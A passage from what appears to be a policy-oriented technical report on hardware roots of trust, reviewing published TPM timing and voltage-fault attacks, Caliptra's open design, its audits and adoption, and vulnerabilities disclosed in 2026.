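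The network attack targeted a VPN server, which gives remote users access to a private network and proves its identity by signing. Moghimi and colleagues set up strongSwan, an open-source VPN program, with a key that Intel's TPM had created as an attestation key and still held. A client that keeps connecting receives a new signature each time and can time the replies. Network delays blurred the measurements, so the researchers switched to nonces with eight leading zeros and kept only about one in five of those. After about 5 hours and 16 minutes, they had enough to calculate the key, which would let an attacker impersonate the server. The client and server were on the same local network, and the attack would be harder over a busier or longer connection.

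The STMicroelectronics result is the more embarrassing one for certification, because that chip had an EAL4+ certificate under requirements that explicitly include timing attacks.

Intel learned of the problem on 1 February 2019. Eleven days later it replied that its TPM contained an outdated version of its own cryptographic library, in which other researchers had already found similar leaks. It released a firmware update on 12 November. STMicroelectronics learned of its flaw on 15 May and supplied a corrected TPM. On 12 September the researchers confirmed that the corrected TPM resisted their attack. The fixes prevent new leaks, but a key that someone has already recovered stays compromised until its owner replaces it.

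### A wider sample: TPMScan

TPM-FAIL covered only one discrete TPM from each of three vendors. *TPMScan* (Svenda, Dufka and colleagues, 2024) used data collected over seven years on 78 firmware versions from AMD, Infineon, Intel, Microsoft, Nuvoton and STMicroelectronics, the newest from mid-2023. Much of the data came from volunteers who ran the researchers' program on their own computers. For 45 of the versions, the data included at least 1,000 elliptic-curve signatures for each supported combination of curve and method. The program made temporary test keys that it could export, so the researchers could calculate every nonce and look for patterns. The researchers published their data and tools, and the conference where they presented the work has marked the results as reproduced.

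The worst flaw was again in Intel's firmware TPM. In three versions, the last 32 bits of every ECDSA and ECSchnorr nonce were the same, so each signature leaked 32 bits of information instead of four. By the counting argument, eight signatures should almost determine the key. In practice the researchers needed nine, and they didn't have to time anything. An attacker who finds nine old signatures from one of these TPMs can still calculate the key, even if the owner has since updated the firmware. Later versions don't have the flaw, but Intel never announced it. Svenda and colleagues suggest that Intel either fixed it quietly or removed it by accident during a larger rewrite.

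Nuvoton's firmware version 1.3.2.8, which had signed in constant time in TPM-FAIL, still did so for ECDSA, but it leaked timing information in two other signature methods and in key generation. Nuvoton seems to have had a safe multiplication routine but used it in only one place. In a later version, certified by the French authorities, the first bit of every ECSchnorr nonce was 1. This bias reveals too little for a practical attack, but a simple statistical test would have caught it.

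TPMScan, by Svenda and colleagues, found timing leaks in elliptic-curve operations at Intel, Nuvoton and STMicroelectronics, and reported none at AMD, Infineon or Microsoft. These results don't reliably rank the vendors, because the study included only one Microsoft version and didn't cover physical attacks, against which AMD's firmware TPMs did badly.

A vendor's name is also little help in identifying which code is in a TPM. The researchers could see from patterns in the RSA keys that Intel had changed its prime-generation method three times and Infineon twice. They found no such changes at AMD, Nuvoton or STMicroelectronics. The certification documents they examined contained no explanation of the changes.

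The TPMs differed even in what they could do. All of them supported RSA and the SHA-256 hash function, but only 41% supported the 384-bit elliptic curve and 28% the SHA-384 hash function, both of which have since become mandatory for PCs. A verifier that required these newer algorithms would have rejected most of the versions in the sample, however secure they were. Two Nuvoton versions produced ECDAA signatures that didn't match any published edition of the specification.

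Manufacturers also differ in how they generate a TPM's endorsement key, the long-term key that identifies it as genuine. The specification allows them to generate this key outside the chip and load it during production, which is faster but means that the private key has existed in the factory's equipment. Svenda and colleagues found signs of this in Infineon and Nuvoton TPMs, but not in AMD's or Intel's firmware TPMs. STMicroelectronics describes the practice in its certification documents. Generating keys outside the chip may have protected Infineon's endorsement keys from ROCA. The two that Svenda and colleagues could check from ROCA-vulnerable chips didn't have the ROCA pattern, presumably because other equipment had generated them.

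AMD and Microsoft have each written TPM firmware for Pluton, the Microsoft security processor that AMD builds into some of its chips, which allows a rare comparison of two vendors' firmware on closely related hardware. AES encryption took a median of 210 milliseconds with AMD's firmware and 26 with Microsoft's. AMD's firmware otherwise behaved much like its older firmware TPMs, so AMD may have adapted its existing code. But it generated RSA keys surprisingly fast, in 414 milliseconds compared with 2,129 for Microsoft's. Svenda and colleagues suspect that AMD's firmware generates these keys outside Pluton, where the new private key would be less well protected. They couldn't confirm this because an outsider can't observe where inside a processor a calculation runs. The protection that two vendors' TPMs provide can therefore be hard to compare even when both use a common security processor.

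The vendors' security notices were incomplete. Intel listed the versions affected by TPM-FAIL but not those with the 32-bit flaw. Nuvoton didn't report the leaks in its other signature methods. An owner who relied on the notices would have concluded that some vulnerable TPMs were safe.

### Why a firmware TPM depends on the processor around it

Unlike a discrete TPM, a firmware TPM doesn't have its own processor and memory. On AMD chips it runs on the AMD Secure Processor, a small ARM core that starts before the main cores and is the root of trust for the whole chip. The Secure Processor's boot ROM checks the first replaceable firmware, which is eventually followed by a small operating system that runs the TPM as one of its programs.

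The TPM stores its permanent data outside the processor, in the motherboard flash memory that also holds the computer's startup firmware. The Secure Processor encrypts this data with keys that it derives from a secret unique to each chip. Anyone who can run their own code on the Secure Processor can therefore derive those keys and read the TPM's data, even if the TPM program itself has no errors.

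This dependence also affects which flaws a vendor can repair. *faulTPM* (Jacob, Werling and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier memory error in AMD's TPM program and another in the boot ROM of AMD's first-generation Zen processors and their Zen+ successors. AMD corrected the first with an update. It fixed the second in later designs, but the chips it had already sold will always have it.

Discrete TPMs have a different weakness. They communicate with the main processor over wires on the motherboard, and someone with inexpensive equipment can intercept what they send, including any disk-encryption key the TPM releases. Jacob and colleagues therefore consider a firmware TPM safer for a disk that unlocks without a PIN, and a discrete TPM safer for private keys that should never leave the TPM, such as attestation keys.

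### Voltage faults in AMD's Secure Processor

In *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, Buhren, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021) attacked the Secure Processor in AMD's Epyc server chips. These chips can encrypt the memory of each customer's virtual machine so the cloud company running the server can't read it. They also sign attestation reports so the customer can check this protection remotely.

The attack defeated one of the first checks in the boot process. AMD's firmware carries a public key, and the boot ROM compares a fingerprint of that key with a copy built into the ROM. If they match, the ROM uses the key to check the firmware. A very brief drop in supply voltage sometimes disrupted the comparison, so that the ROM accepted the researchers' key and the chip then treated their code as AMD's.

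Buhren and colleagues succeeded on Epyc chips from all three generations that supported the feature, Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3. The equipment cost about $42, and they prepared one of the servers in under four hours. Fewer than 1 in 500 attempts worked, but the equipment could repeat them automatically, and a success took 13.5 to 46.5 minutes on average, depending on the chip.

The researchers extracted the chips' endorsement keys, which on these processors sign the attestation reports. An attacker with such a key can use any computer to forge a report, without further access to the chip. They also found that a customer's check would succeed on a server with modified security firmware, because the report contains a measurement of the customer's virtual machine, and changing the firmware doesn't alter that measurement.

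With Zen 3, AMD had introduced a defence against stolen keys. It ties the signing key to the firmware version, so a verifier can refuse reports from chips with old firmware. In simplified form, the chip starts with a secret for the highest possible version, 255, and hashes it once for each step down to the version it is running:

secret(v − 1) = H(secret(v))

A hash is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse, so firmware at version 10 can derive the secrets for version 9 and below, but not for version 11. If someone steals the secret for version 10, AMD can release version 11, and verifiers can stop accepting anything older. The scheme depends on nobody obtaining the starting secret. Buhren and colleagues obtained it on their Zen 3 chip because they controlled the chip from the earliest stage of boot. They could produce valid signing keys for every firmware version, including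 versions that AMD had not yet written.

In 2023, Jacob and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the 2021 attack, exploited the same weakness to attack firmware TPMs. They tested three consumer systems: a Zen 3 Lenovo laptop, a Zen 3 desktop and a Zen 2 desktop. They obtained everything the TPM had stored. Their equipment cost about $195, and with practice they needed two to three hours of physical access to a new machine.

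Once Jacob and colleagues had the chip's secret, they needed only a fresh copy of the motherboard's flash memory and about 15 minutes to read the TPM again. The secret never changes, so someone could extract it before a laptop reaches its buyer and use it years later. The attack also bypassed the TPM's limit on password guesses. The researchers estimate that guessing a four-digit PIN for Windows disk encryption would take about three and a half days with an intact discrete TPM and half a second with a compromised firmware TPM.

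AMD couldn't fix this with an update because the vulnerable check is in the boot ROM, and new firmware can't protect its keys from someone who controls the processor it runs on. Jacob and colleagues expected a fix in the next generation of processors at the earliest. They note that Intel had already added circuits to its security processor to detect this kind of disturbance, but they didn't test how well those circuits work.

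AMD's reply, in Tom's Hardware's *AMD TPM Exploit*, connected the attack with the 2021 research, described physical attacks as "typically outside the scope of processor architecture security mitigations", and said the company was developing hardware protections for future products. Treating physical attacks as out of scope is reasonable for an ordinary PC, whose owner wants to keep other people out. But Epyc's attestation was meant to protect customers from the people running the server, who, like an operator evading a chip rule, can spend as much time alone with the chip as they need.

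### What shared code would have changed

The record supports the claim that one good implementation, shared by all vendors, would have prevented some of these failures, but it doesn't support that claim for others. Caliptra's supporters could still reasonably argue that a shared implementation would have prevented most of them.

| Failure | Where it arose | Likely effect of sharing |
|---|---|---|
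| Signing time depends on the nonce (Intel, Nuvoton, STMicroelectronics) | Each vendor's own code | Prevented by a shared constant-time routine; spread by a shared careless one |
| Last 32 bits of the nonce fixed (Intel) | Intel's own code | Kept out of Intel's TPMs by a sound shared routine; spread if it had been in the shared code |
| Missing checks on commands and keys (several vendors) | The Trusted Computing Group's published code | Sharing did spread them |
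| Voltage drop defeats a boot check (AMD) | AMD's boot ROM and circuit | No help from shared TPM code; a shared hardware design could include a defence or spread the weakness |

The timing leaks are the best argument for sharing a design. Programmers knew how to write constant-time code long before 2019, and Nuvoton had done it for ECDSA. If every vendor had used Nuvoton's routine, Moghimi and colleagues would probably have recovered no keys.

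But a good routine has to be used everywhere and kept up to date, and even single companies found this difficult. Nuvoton left its other signature methods unprotected. Intel's TPM team used the company's shared cryptographic library, but had an old copy. Vendors sharing a design would face the same problem, and none of them could make the others update.

The timing leaks also weaken the case for separate designs. The two-vendor example at the beginning assumed that failures were independent and multiplied their probabilities. Intel and STMicroelectronics probably had no signing code in common, since their leaks followed different patterns, yet both skipped leading zeros to save time. This is an obvious shortcut, and ordinary tests don't reveal the leak because the signatures are valid. Researchers who develop a new attack also tend to try it on every vendor's product at once. One project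 tested four vendors' products and broke two of them within a few months. The chance of joint failure is therefore higher than the product of the individual probabilities, even when the designs share no code.

Intel's 32-bit flaw is mainly an argument for openness, which is separate from sharing a design. Svenda and colleagues had to collect signatures from volunteers' computers to find a flaw that someone reading the source code might have noticed quickly. Intel could have published its code without adopting a common design with its competitors, and vendors that shared a closed design could all have the same flaw in their products for years.

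A shared specification can spread mistakes too. Jacob and colleagues cite Han and others, who found that an attacker could reset and forge a TPM's boot record by exploiting how it handles a computer's sleep mode. One of the two weaknesses they used came from an unclear part of the TPM 2.0 specification. Vendors who write all their own code can still have such a flaw because they implement the same specification.

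Shared TPM code would have made no difference to the voltage attacks, since the attackers took control before the TPM program started. A shared hardware design, however, might have spread the weakness to other companies' chips. AMD uses its Secure Processor in servers, desktops and laptops, and the weakness was present in all three and across several generations. Adapting the equipment to each new motherboard took the researchers hours, whereas finding the weakness had been a research project. If other companies had built the same boot ROM and circuit into their chips, an attacker could have started on those with most of the work already done.

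## Caliptra: one hardware design and firmware for many vendors

AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced Caliptra in October 2022, a year after researchers used a brief voltage drop to defeat a boot check in AMD's server chips. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the design's specification, cites that attack as an example of what someone in the supply chain could do with enough time. But the founders complained that vendors' roots of trust differed too much, not that any particular one was weak.

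The Open Compute Project, through which data-centre operators and their suppliers share hardware designs, published the founders' joint statement. It describes long-standing "inconsistency in the security properties" of roots of trust, which companies had worked around by putting separate security chips on the motherboard. Confidential computing made this workaround inadequate, because a cloud provider that promises not to see its customers' data needs every chip that handles the data to prove what it is running. The founders noted in their Hot Chips slides that customers can also see the measurements that prove this.

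*Caliptra*, an early article by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, adds a commercial reason. Microsoft and Google each wanted a different root of trust inside the chips they bought. SemiAnalysis understood that AMD, faced with both requests, tried to get the two companies to agree. The firm also expected Microsoft and Google to eventually require Caliptra from their chip suppliers.

The specification gives three reasons for publishing RTL and firmware with the text. Vendors that use the same code avoid common mistakes and don't have to start each design from scratch, and outsiders can see how the root of trust works. The timing leaks in Intel's and STMicroelectronics' TPMs are an example of such a mistake. The founders also wanted to keep Caliptra small. Hemaprabhu Jayanna of AMD said that it was "not a landing pad for vendor 'value adds'", and Bryan Kelly of Microsoft told SemiAnalysis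 that security hardware often gets weaker because people keep adding other features to it.

In December 2022 the project joined CHIPS Alliance, which, according to CHIPS Alliance (2022), would oversee the RTL, the firmware and the tests.

### One boot, step by step

Caliptra is a small computer inside a larger chip. It has its own processor, memory, boot ROM and cryptography circuits, and a "key vault" that holds secrets. Firmware can make the hardware use a key in the vault but can't read the key. The rest of the chip communicates with Caliptra through a mailbox, a block of memory where it writes commands and reads replies.

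*Caliptra 2.1*, by Microsoft employee Bryankel (2025), puts the complete current design at 1,640,145 logic gates, about 62% of them for cryptography and key handling. Microsoft's Hot Chips slides (2025) attribute 521,368 gates to a single circuit for post-quantum cryptography, which should resist attacks by quantum computers.

The boot process depends on a random secret that is unique to each chip and stored encrypted in its fuses. At power-on, Caliptra's hardware decrypts the secret, derives a first key from it and erases the decrypted copy. The boot ROM then sets up two identities. The manufacturer's identity lasts for the life of the chip, and the vendor certifies it at the factory. The owner's identity also depends on two 16-byte values that the owner can burn into fuses after delivery, so someone who stole the device secret before delivery can't calculate it.

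That protects owners from dishonest suppliers. It is less useful to a regulator who suspects the owner, because the specification assumes the attacker can't extract the new values after installation.

Meanwhile, the rest of the chip starts its own ROM, which copies Caliptra's firmware into the mailbox. The firmware consists of two programs, the "first mutable code" and the runtime firmware, along with a signed manifest that describes them. Caliptra's ROM makes the following checks:

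1. It compares a fingerprint of the vendor's public keys with the one in the fuses, and confirms that the vendor hasn't revoked the keys in use.
2. If the fuses contain a fingerprint of the owner's keys, it checks those keys as well.
3. It verifies the vendor's signature and the owner's signature on the manifest.
4. It hashes both programs and compares the results with the manifest.
5. It refuses firmware with a security version below the minimum in the fuses, unless the vendor has switched this protection off.

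The voltage attack on AMD's chips defeated a check much like the first one. The specification therefore calls for critical code to repeat such checks and for the chip to monitor its voltage and other conditions.

If every check passes, the ROM derives a secret for the first mutable code, which then derives one for the runtime firmware. In simplified form:

secret₁ = f(secret₀, H(first mutable code), security state)

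secret₂ = f(secret₁, H(runtime firmware))

Here secret₀ belongs to the owner's identity, H is a hash function, and f combines its inputs so that nobody can recover them from the result. The security state includes whether the chip's debugging interface is open. Each secret produces a key pair, and each stage signs a certificate for the next stage's key. Changing either program therefore changes the keys, and the certificates contain the new fingerprints.

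The first mutable code withholds secret₁ and its own signing key from the runtime firmware, because malicious runtime firmware could otherwise issue itself a certificate containing a legitimate program's fingerprint.

The runtime firmware then handles requests from the rest of the chip, for example to record a measurement, check a signature or sign a message. A verifier sends a random number, and Caliptra signs it with a key that depends on the recorded measurements. The chain of certificates connects that key to the vendor's certificate authority.

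Cloud operators also want to update firmware without restarting a server, which makes attestation harder. Suppose firmware version B has a flaw. One chip goes from version A to B to C, and another goes directly from A to C. Both now run version C, but malicious code may have tampered with the first while it ran B. Caliptra keeps the current measurement and a cumulative one, which it updates with the same "extend" operation as a TPM. A verifier with a log of the updates can recalculate the cumulative value to find out whether version B has run since the last full restart.

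### What the version 2 subsystem changes

In version 1, the chip vendor's own boot code loads Caliptra's firmware and gives Caliptra a measurement of whatever the vendor's code started before that. Caliptra can't check whether this measurement is true. *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023), a review by the security company NCC Group, concluded that the vendor's boot code was therefore the real root of the measurements and recommended that Caliptra load its own firmware.

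Version 2 keeps this arrangement as an option called passive mode and adds another called subsystem mode. The subsystem includes a second processor, the Manufacturer Control Unit, which runs the vendor's own firmware, and controllers for the fuses and the stages of the chip's life. In subsystem mode, another component on the motherboard sends the firmware to the chip in pieces. Caliptra authenticates its own firmware first, then a manifest for the rest of the chip, and then the control unit's firmware. The control unit fetches everything else and has Caliptra authorise each piece before using it.

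This lets Caliptra check much of the vendor's code, but not all of it. The control unit's boot ROM starts at the same time as Caliptra's and may load settings before Caliptra's firmware is ready. It must report those settings to Caliptra accurately. Caliptra's ROM can store eight such reports, and if the vendor's code needs more, it must disable attestation until the next full restart.

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), a set of project slides, contains a roadmap of the releases:

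| Version | Roadmap date | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | February 2024 | Identity, measurement, attestation and the owner's approval of firmware |
| 1.1 | September 2024 | Bug fixes and more signature functions |
| 2.0 | April 2025 | The subsystem and post-quantum signatures |
| 2.1 | September 2025 | Post-quantum key exchange and key management for encrypted drives |

A chip keeps the RTL and ROM it had when it left the factory, but it can run newer firmware. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the project's main page, lists three combinations of RTL and ROM that can run firmware version 1.2. Two vendors can therefore use unmodified Caliptra and run the same firmware on chips with different circuits and boot ROMs. A verifier needs the RTL, ROM and firmware versions to determine which flaws a chip could have.

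### "As-is, without modification"

The specification calls for vendors to adopt the RTL and firmware "as-is, without modification". This rules out the selective copying that happened with the TPM reference code. A vendor that finds a mistake in Caliptra is therefore supposed to get it fixed in the common release. Anyone can propose a change, but major technical decisions need three-quarters of the vote on a committee of the four founding companies, so at least three must agree.

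Vendors still have some choices under the rule. The CHIPS Alliance integration guide contains settings for the source of random numbers, subsystem mode and the circuit that switches clocks on and off. Vendors are also explicitly allowed to extend the control unit's firmware. CHIPS Alliance supplies a development kit and a sample ROM for it, which makes this part of version 2 more like the TPM model.

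SemiAnalysis reported in 2022 that the project would not allow vendors to use their own forks of the firmware, but neither the licence nor the hardware enforces this. CHIPS Alliance publishes Caliptra's code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to modify it. The chip accepts firmware with valid signatures from its vendor and owner, and the ROM doesn't check for one from the consortium, so a vendor could sign its own fork and its chips would run it.

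A verifier could detect such a fork because the modified firmware would have a different fingerprint from the official release. A modified ROM or circuit would be much harder to detect. The certificates contain fingerprints of the first mutable code and the runtime firmware but not of the ROM, and a modified ROM could report a false fingerprint anyway. Outsiders therefore depend on somebody having inspected the vendor's ROM and circuit design before manufacture.

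### Who checks a Caliptra chip

The project enforces its requirements mainly by controlling use of the Caliptra name. According to Keysight's *Caliptra Audits for OCP S.A.F.E. and CRA Readiness*, a manufacturer must complete a trademark audit before it can claim that a product uses Caliptra. Private companies such as Keysight and Tetrel sell these audits. The founders' committee decides on trademark licensing, so the four founding companies help set the conditions for using the name on their own products.

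The trademark requirements don't cover everything that matters to attestation. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* explains how to install secrets and certificates during manufacture, but vendors can comply with the trademark requirements without following any of its advice.

Many vendors combine the trademark audit with a review under the Open Compute Project's S.A.F.E. programme. Tetrel's *Open Compute Project* describes three levels of review. The first covers attacks from outside the chip, the second adds attacks between components inside the device, and the third covers physical attacks such as fault injection and side channels. The reviews have no pass mark. The reviewer lists the problems, the vendor chooses which to fix, and the reviewer can then produce a short signed report. NCC Group, which also carries out these reviews, says that the vendor decides whether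 to publish the report but must publish it to claim the programme's endorsement. A regulator would need to know the level of the review, the version reviewed, and what the reviewer found.

The common code has had its own reviews. Microsoft hired NCC Group to examine Caliptra in August and September 2023, and two consultants spent 30 person-days on the ROM, the first mutable code and the runtime firmware. They reported 26 issues, none of them critical:

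| Severity | Number |
|---|---|
| High | 2 |
| Medium | 5 |
| Low | 6 |
| Informational | 13 |

One of the two serious flaws was in the ROM. A malicious component elsewhere in the chip could have made Caliptra check a legitimate program and then run a different one. Finding this before manufacture mattered because vendors could not have replaced the ROM in chips they had already made. The reviewers say the project had correctly fixed every finding by 13 October, though their table marks one informational item as "risk accepted".

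Kisliakov and colleagues were particularly pleased that the project had written its firmware in Rust. A Rust program normally stops if it tries to read or write past the end of an array, so Rust would probably have turned all three flaws in the TPM reference code into crashes. But programmers can switch off some of Rust's protections in blocks marked "unsafe". Caliptra had hundreds of these blocks, and the reviewers didn't have time to examine them all.

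The review is also out of date. NCC Group states that the review covered version 0.9. The RTL was formally out of scope, although the reviewers looked briefly at the elliptic-curve circuit. In its 2025 slides, the project claims S.A.F.E. audits of the RTL, ROM and firmware, so the RTL claim must rest on other work. IOActive (2026), another security company, describes its assessment of the open-source code as "ongoing".

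Between outside reviews, the project relies heavily on testing. Bryankel says that each release goes through standard checks for circuit-design errors, and that independent firms use formal verification to prove mathematically that the circuit has certain properties. The project publishes its test programs, results and coverage reports. Antmicro's *Caliptra Documentation* also lists functional tests for FIPS 140. Outsiders have no such material for most physical TPMs. Despite Caliptra's testing, researchers have since found further vulnerabilities in its common code.

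The Caliptra project claims that its design is ready for FIPS certification, but does not claim to have a certificate. In its slides, the project describes version 1.0 as "FIPS L1-Capable", meaning that a product containing that version should be able to reach level 1. It calls the design as a whole "FIPS 140-3 Ready", without giving a separate status for 2.0 or 2.1, and lists compliance for the control unit's development kit as a current plan. Caliptra runs the self-tests that the standard requires, but a certificate for one vendor's chip would not automatically cover another's.

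### What each integrator still has to supply

The common design depends on parts and procedures that each vendor provides:

| Matter | What Caliptra provides | What the integrator does |
|---|---|---|
| Device secret | Decryption at boot and protected storage | Puts the secret in the fuses and prevents copies from leaking |
| Identity | A certificate request from each chip | Runs the certificate authority that answers it |
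| Random numbers | The digital part of the generator | Supplies the physical noise source |
| Memory and fuses | The connections and the rules for using them | Supplies the components |
| The rest of the chip's firmware | Storage and signing of measurements | Measures the code accurately and before it runs |
| Debugging | Erases secrets when the interface opens | Reports the chip's true state to Caliptra |
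| Old firmware | A minimum version number in fuses | Decides whether to use it |
| Physical attack | Some defences in the logic and code | Adds sensors, shielding and protected fuses |

Measuring the rest of the chip's firmware is probably the most important of these for a chip rule. A regulator cares less about Caliptra's own firmware than about the code that counts computations or reports a chip's location, and Caliptra gets its measurements of that code from the integrator's firmware. The specification's threat table includes the chip sending Caliptra false measurements, but the countermeasure entry is blank.

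Caliptra's security also depends on how the chip is manufactured. In version 1.0, someone with access to the production line could replace the chip's certificate request with their own, and the vendor's certificate authority would then certify the attacker's key as a genuine Caliptra chip. Version 2.0 protects these requests against tampering. It also lets Caliptra generate the device secret itself and pass it directly to the fuse controller. But vendors can still use a secret from outside the chip, as some TPM makers appear to do with their endorsement keys. The safety of that secret then depends on the factory's equipment and staff.

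### The specifications underneath

Caliptra's shared code implements shared specifications. It derives one key from another at each boot stage using DICE, another Trusted Computing Group standard. Its commands for recording measurements and signing with the resulting keys follow a related standard, the DICE Protection Environment. Other companies can implement both standards without using Caliptra's code.

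The same is true of SPDM, the message protocol that Nvidia's H100 also uses. In a Caliptra-based chip, the program that answers SPDM messages runs on the vendor's processor or on the control unit and gets the signature from Caliptra. Two Caliptra-based chips can therefore have different SPDM programs with different bugs.

A mistake or ambiguity in one of these standards could affect both Caliptra and its competitors, just as an unclear passage about sleep mode in the TPM specification affected TPMs from more than one vendor. The standards can also be less open than the code. When Kisliakov and colleagues reviewed Caliptra, only members of the Trusted Computing Group could see the latest draft of the Protection Environment standard, so the reviewers had to compare the public code with an older version of the standard.

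Caliptra doesn't replace every use of a TPM. It doesn't "seal" data, which means locking the data so that only a machine in a particular state can open it. The specification suggests using a TPM or a similar component for sealing, while Caliptra proves the state of the chip.

### Adoption in late 2026

The founders' early target dates were optimistic. SemiAnalysis reported in 2022 that Google and Microsoft aimed to put Caliptra in their own chips in 2024, and that AMD would follow soon after. In April 2024, after the founders had finished version 1.0, Dark Reading's *Chip Giants Finalize Spec to Bake Security Into Silicon* (2024) gave 2026 as the expected date for the first chips.

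More recent statements are positive but vague. Bryankel wrote in October 2025 of "broad adoption" without naming a chip. ABI Research's *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks*, an analyst's note, describes cloud providers as increasingly embedding Caliptra. The products and plans with names attached are more modest:

| Product | What it does | Caliptra version | Basis for the claim |
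|---|---|---|---|
| Axiado TCU | Controls and secures a server | 1.0, as an option | Axiado's announcement and demonstration |
| ASPEED AST2700 | Lets administrators manage a server remotely | Not stated | Hardware that a technology site photographed |
| Google's and Microsoft's own chips | Not stated | Not stated | A 2022 report of plans for 2024 |

Axiado announced Caliptra as an option for its control chips and later demonstrated them in servers with AMD's EPYC processors. Caliptra was in Axiado's chip, not AMD's, so the demonstration doesn't show that AMD has adopted the design for EPYC. ServeTheHome, a site that reviews server hardware, showed the ASPEED chip on a circuit board and listed Caliptra among the chip's new features. That is evidence that ASPEED has working chips, but not of how many it has sold.

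Neither of these products is a main processor or an AI accelerator. No public statement described here identifies an AMD, Google, Microsoft or Nvidia accelerator that ships with Caliptra. Such accelerators may exist, since a company can include Caliptra without advertising it and isn't supposed to advertise it before passing the trademark audit. A regulator would have to ask each vendor which of its chips contain Caliptra, which version they use, and who audited them.

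Many companies have shown interest in the project. Antmicro's *Caliptra*, a version of the project's website, lists Marvell and the TPM maker Nuvoton among the community's members. CHIPS Alliance has announced Caliptra-related sessions for the Open Compute Project's summit on 12–15 October 2026, with speakers from its member companies, including Intel and all four founders. But joining the project or speaking about it doesn't commit a company to using the design in any particular chip.

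## Flaws found in Caliptra's common code

Between June and August 2026, the Caliptra project published five vulnerabilities in the code that it asks vendors to use unmodified. All five are in version 2. The project itself rated their severity on CVSS, a standard scale from 0 to 10.

| Vulnerability | Severity | Affected versions | What an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-5818 | High, 7.2 | Firmware 2.0.0–2.0.1 and 2.1.0 | High privileges and access from a neighbouring system |
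| CVE-2026-6458 | Medium, 5.1 | Firmware 2.0.0–2.0.1 and 2.1.0 | Low privileges and access from a neighbouring system |
| CVE-2026-7328 | Medium, 6.8 | Firmware 2.1.0 | Local access and permission to send Caliptra commands |
| CVE-2026-11835 | Medium, 5.6 | ROM 2.1.0–2.1.1 | Control of another processor's firmware inside the chip |
| CVE-2026-11836 | Low, 1.8 | ROM 2.0.0–2.0.2 and 2.1.0–2.1.1; firmware 2.0.0–2.0.1 and 2.1.0 | Access to the service that signs the vendor's debugging permits |

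CVE-2026-5818 affects the control unit, the second processor in version 2's subsystem. Operators can update its firmware without restarting the server, and Caliptra should verify the new firmware first. But according to the open vulnerability database OSV's entry *CVE-2026-5818* (2026), Caliptra's code misinterpreted the result of one of its own functions. An attacker could therefore get unverified firmware into the control unit.

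Caliptra can encrypt data for the rest of the chip and add a tag that reveals any later change. OSV's *CVE-2026-6458* (2026) explains that when a program sent the data in several pieces without an unencrypted header, Caliptra left the first piece out of the tag, so someone could alter that piece unnoticed.

In CVE-2026-7328, three commands accepted a memory address without checking it or the caller's permission to use it, so a local attacker could stop Caliptra from working. Any further damage is "integration-specific", according to OSV's *CVE-2026-7328* (2026), because it depends on what else the vendor has connected to the same internal bus. The same flaw in the common code can therefore be much more serious in some vendors' chips than in others.

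CVE-2026-11836 concerns the permits that let engineers open the debugging interface on a finished chip. Each permit should work on only one chip, but Caliptra didn't check which chip it was for. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-11836* (2026), the flaw affects only groups of chips that share a debugging key, and attackers can't reuse old permits.

All five flaws are in functions added in version 2. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra releases* lists the subsystem and the cryptographic services for the rest of the chip among that version's additions. Caliptra now has some of the problems with added features that Bryan Kelly of Microsoft warned about.

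Writing the firmware in Rust didn't prevent these flaws, which are missing checks, a mistaken check and a missing cryptographic step. Code with such flaws is still valid Rust. The three flaws in the TPM reference code, by contrast, are memory errors.

### CVE-2026-11835: different firmware, same report

Of the five flaws, CVE-2026-11835 is the most relevant to a chip rule, although its severity score is only 5.6. This flaw in the boot ROM allowed a chip to run altered firmware while reporting that it was running the original.

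Caliptra's ROM runs again when an operator updates Caliptra's own firmware without a full restart. The new firmware stays in a staging area in memory outside Caliptra until the ROM verifies it and then loads it into Caliptra's memory. This is safe only if nothing can change the firmware between those two steps, so the vendor fixes the address of an approved staging area in the chip's hardware settings.

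According to *CVE-2026-11835 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the ROM didn't check that the address it received was the approved one. The firmware could therefore be in memory that other parts of the chip could still write to, so the ROM could verify one program and load another.

Attestation didn't reveal the change because it still reported the fingerprint of the firmware that the ROM had verified. Caliptra's signing keys also depend on that fingerprint, so the altered firmware would presumably have received the same keys as the original. A remote verifier would have seen a valid signature, a valid certificate chain and the expected measurements.

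Kisliakov and colleagues had found the same kind of mistake elsewhere in the ROM in 2023, and the project fixed it. In the same review, they praised Caliptra's command mailbox as an effective defence against such mistakes, because its hardware lets only one component use it at a time. Version 2.1 reduced the mailbox to 16 KiB in subsystem mode, which is probably too small for a complete firmware image. If that is why the firmware is now held in outside memory, the project gave up a protection that its auditors had praised. The smaller mailbox would then also explain why version 2.0 doesn't have the flaw.

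### Why finished chips keep a ROM flaw

Manufacturers build the contents of a boot ROM into the physical layers of the chip, so no update can change them once the chip is made. The Caliptra project has corrected the code, but vendors can use the correction only in chips they haven't made yet. In finished chips, newer firmware can't take over the faulty step, because the ROM decides what to load before that firmware runs.

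Three conditions limit this particular flaw:

- The chip must use subsystem mode. Caliptra's older passive mode is not affected.
- The attacker must already control the control unit's firmware.
- The control unit must be able to write to unprotected memory that Caliptra can also reach.

The last condition depends on the integrator, so the flaw may be exploitable in one chip but not in another with the same ROM. The second condition is hard to meet even for an operator who owns the machine, because Caliptra checks the control unit's firmware before that firmware runs. CVE-2026-5818 was a flaw in one such check, so installing the fix for it also makes the ROM flaw harder to exploit. This is the closest that the owner of a finished chip can get to a repair.

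There is no sign that anyone has used the flaw in an attack. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026) notes that it isn't on the US government's list of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited. This gives a regulator little reassurance, since a successful attack would leave the chip's reports looking normal.

It is unclear whether any product on sale contains ROM 2.1.0 or 2.1.1. Axiado offers Caliptra 1.0, which is outside the affected range. PUFsecurity (2026), a supplier of security circuits, said in October that its technology was in ASPEED's Caliptra products, in security systems from several large memory makers and in networking chips, but it gave no ROM versions. According to EE World's *Side-channel protection meets open-source silicon trust*, Rambus ships a larger security block that works alongside an unmodified Caliptra core, but the article doesn't give a version either.

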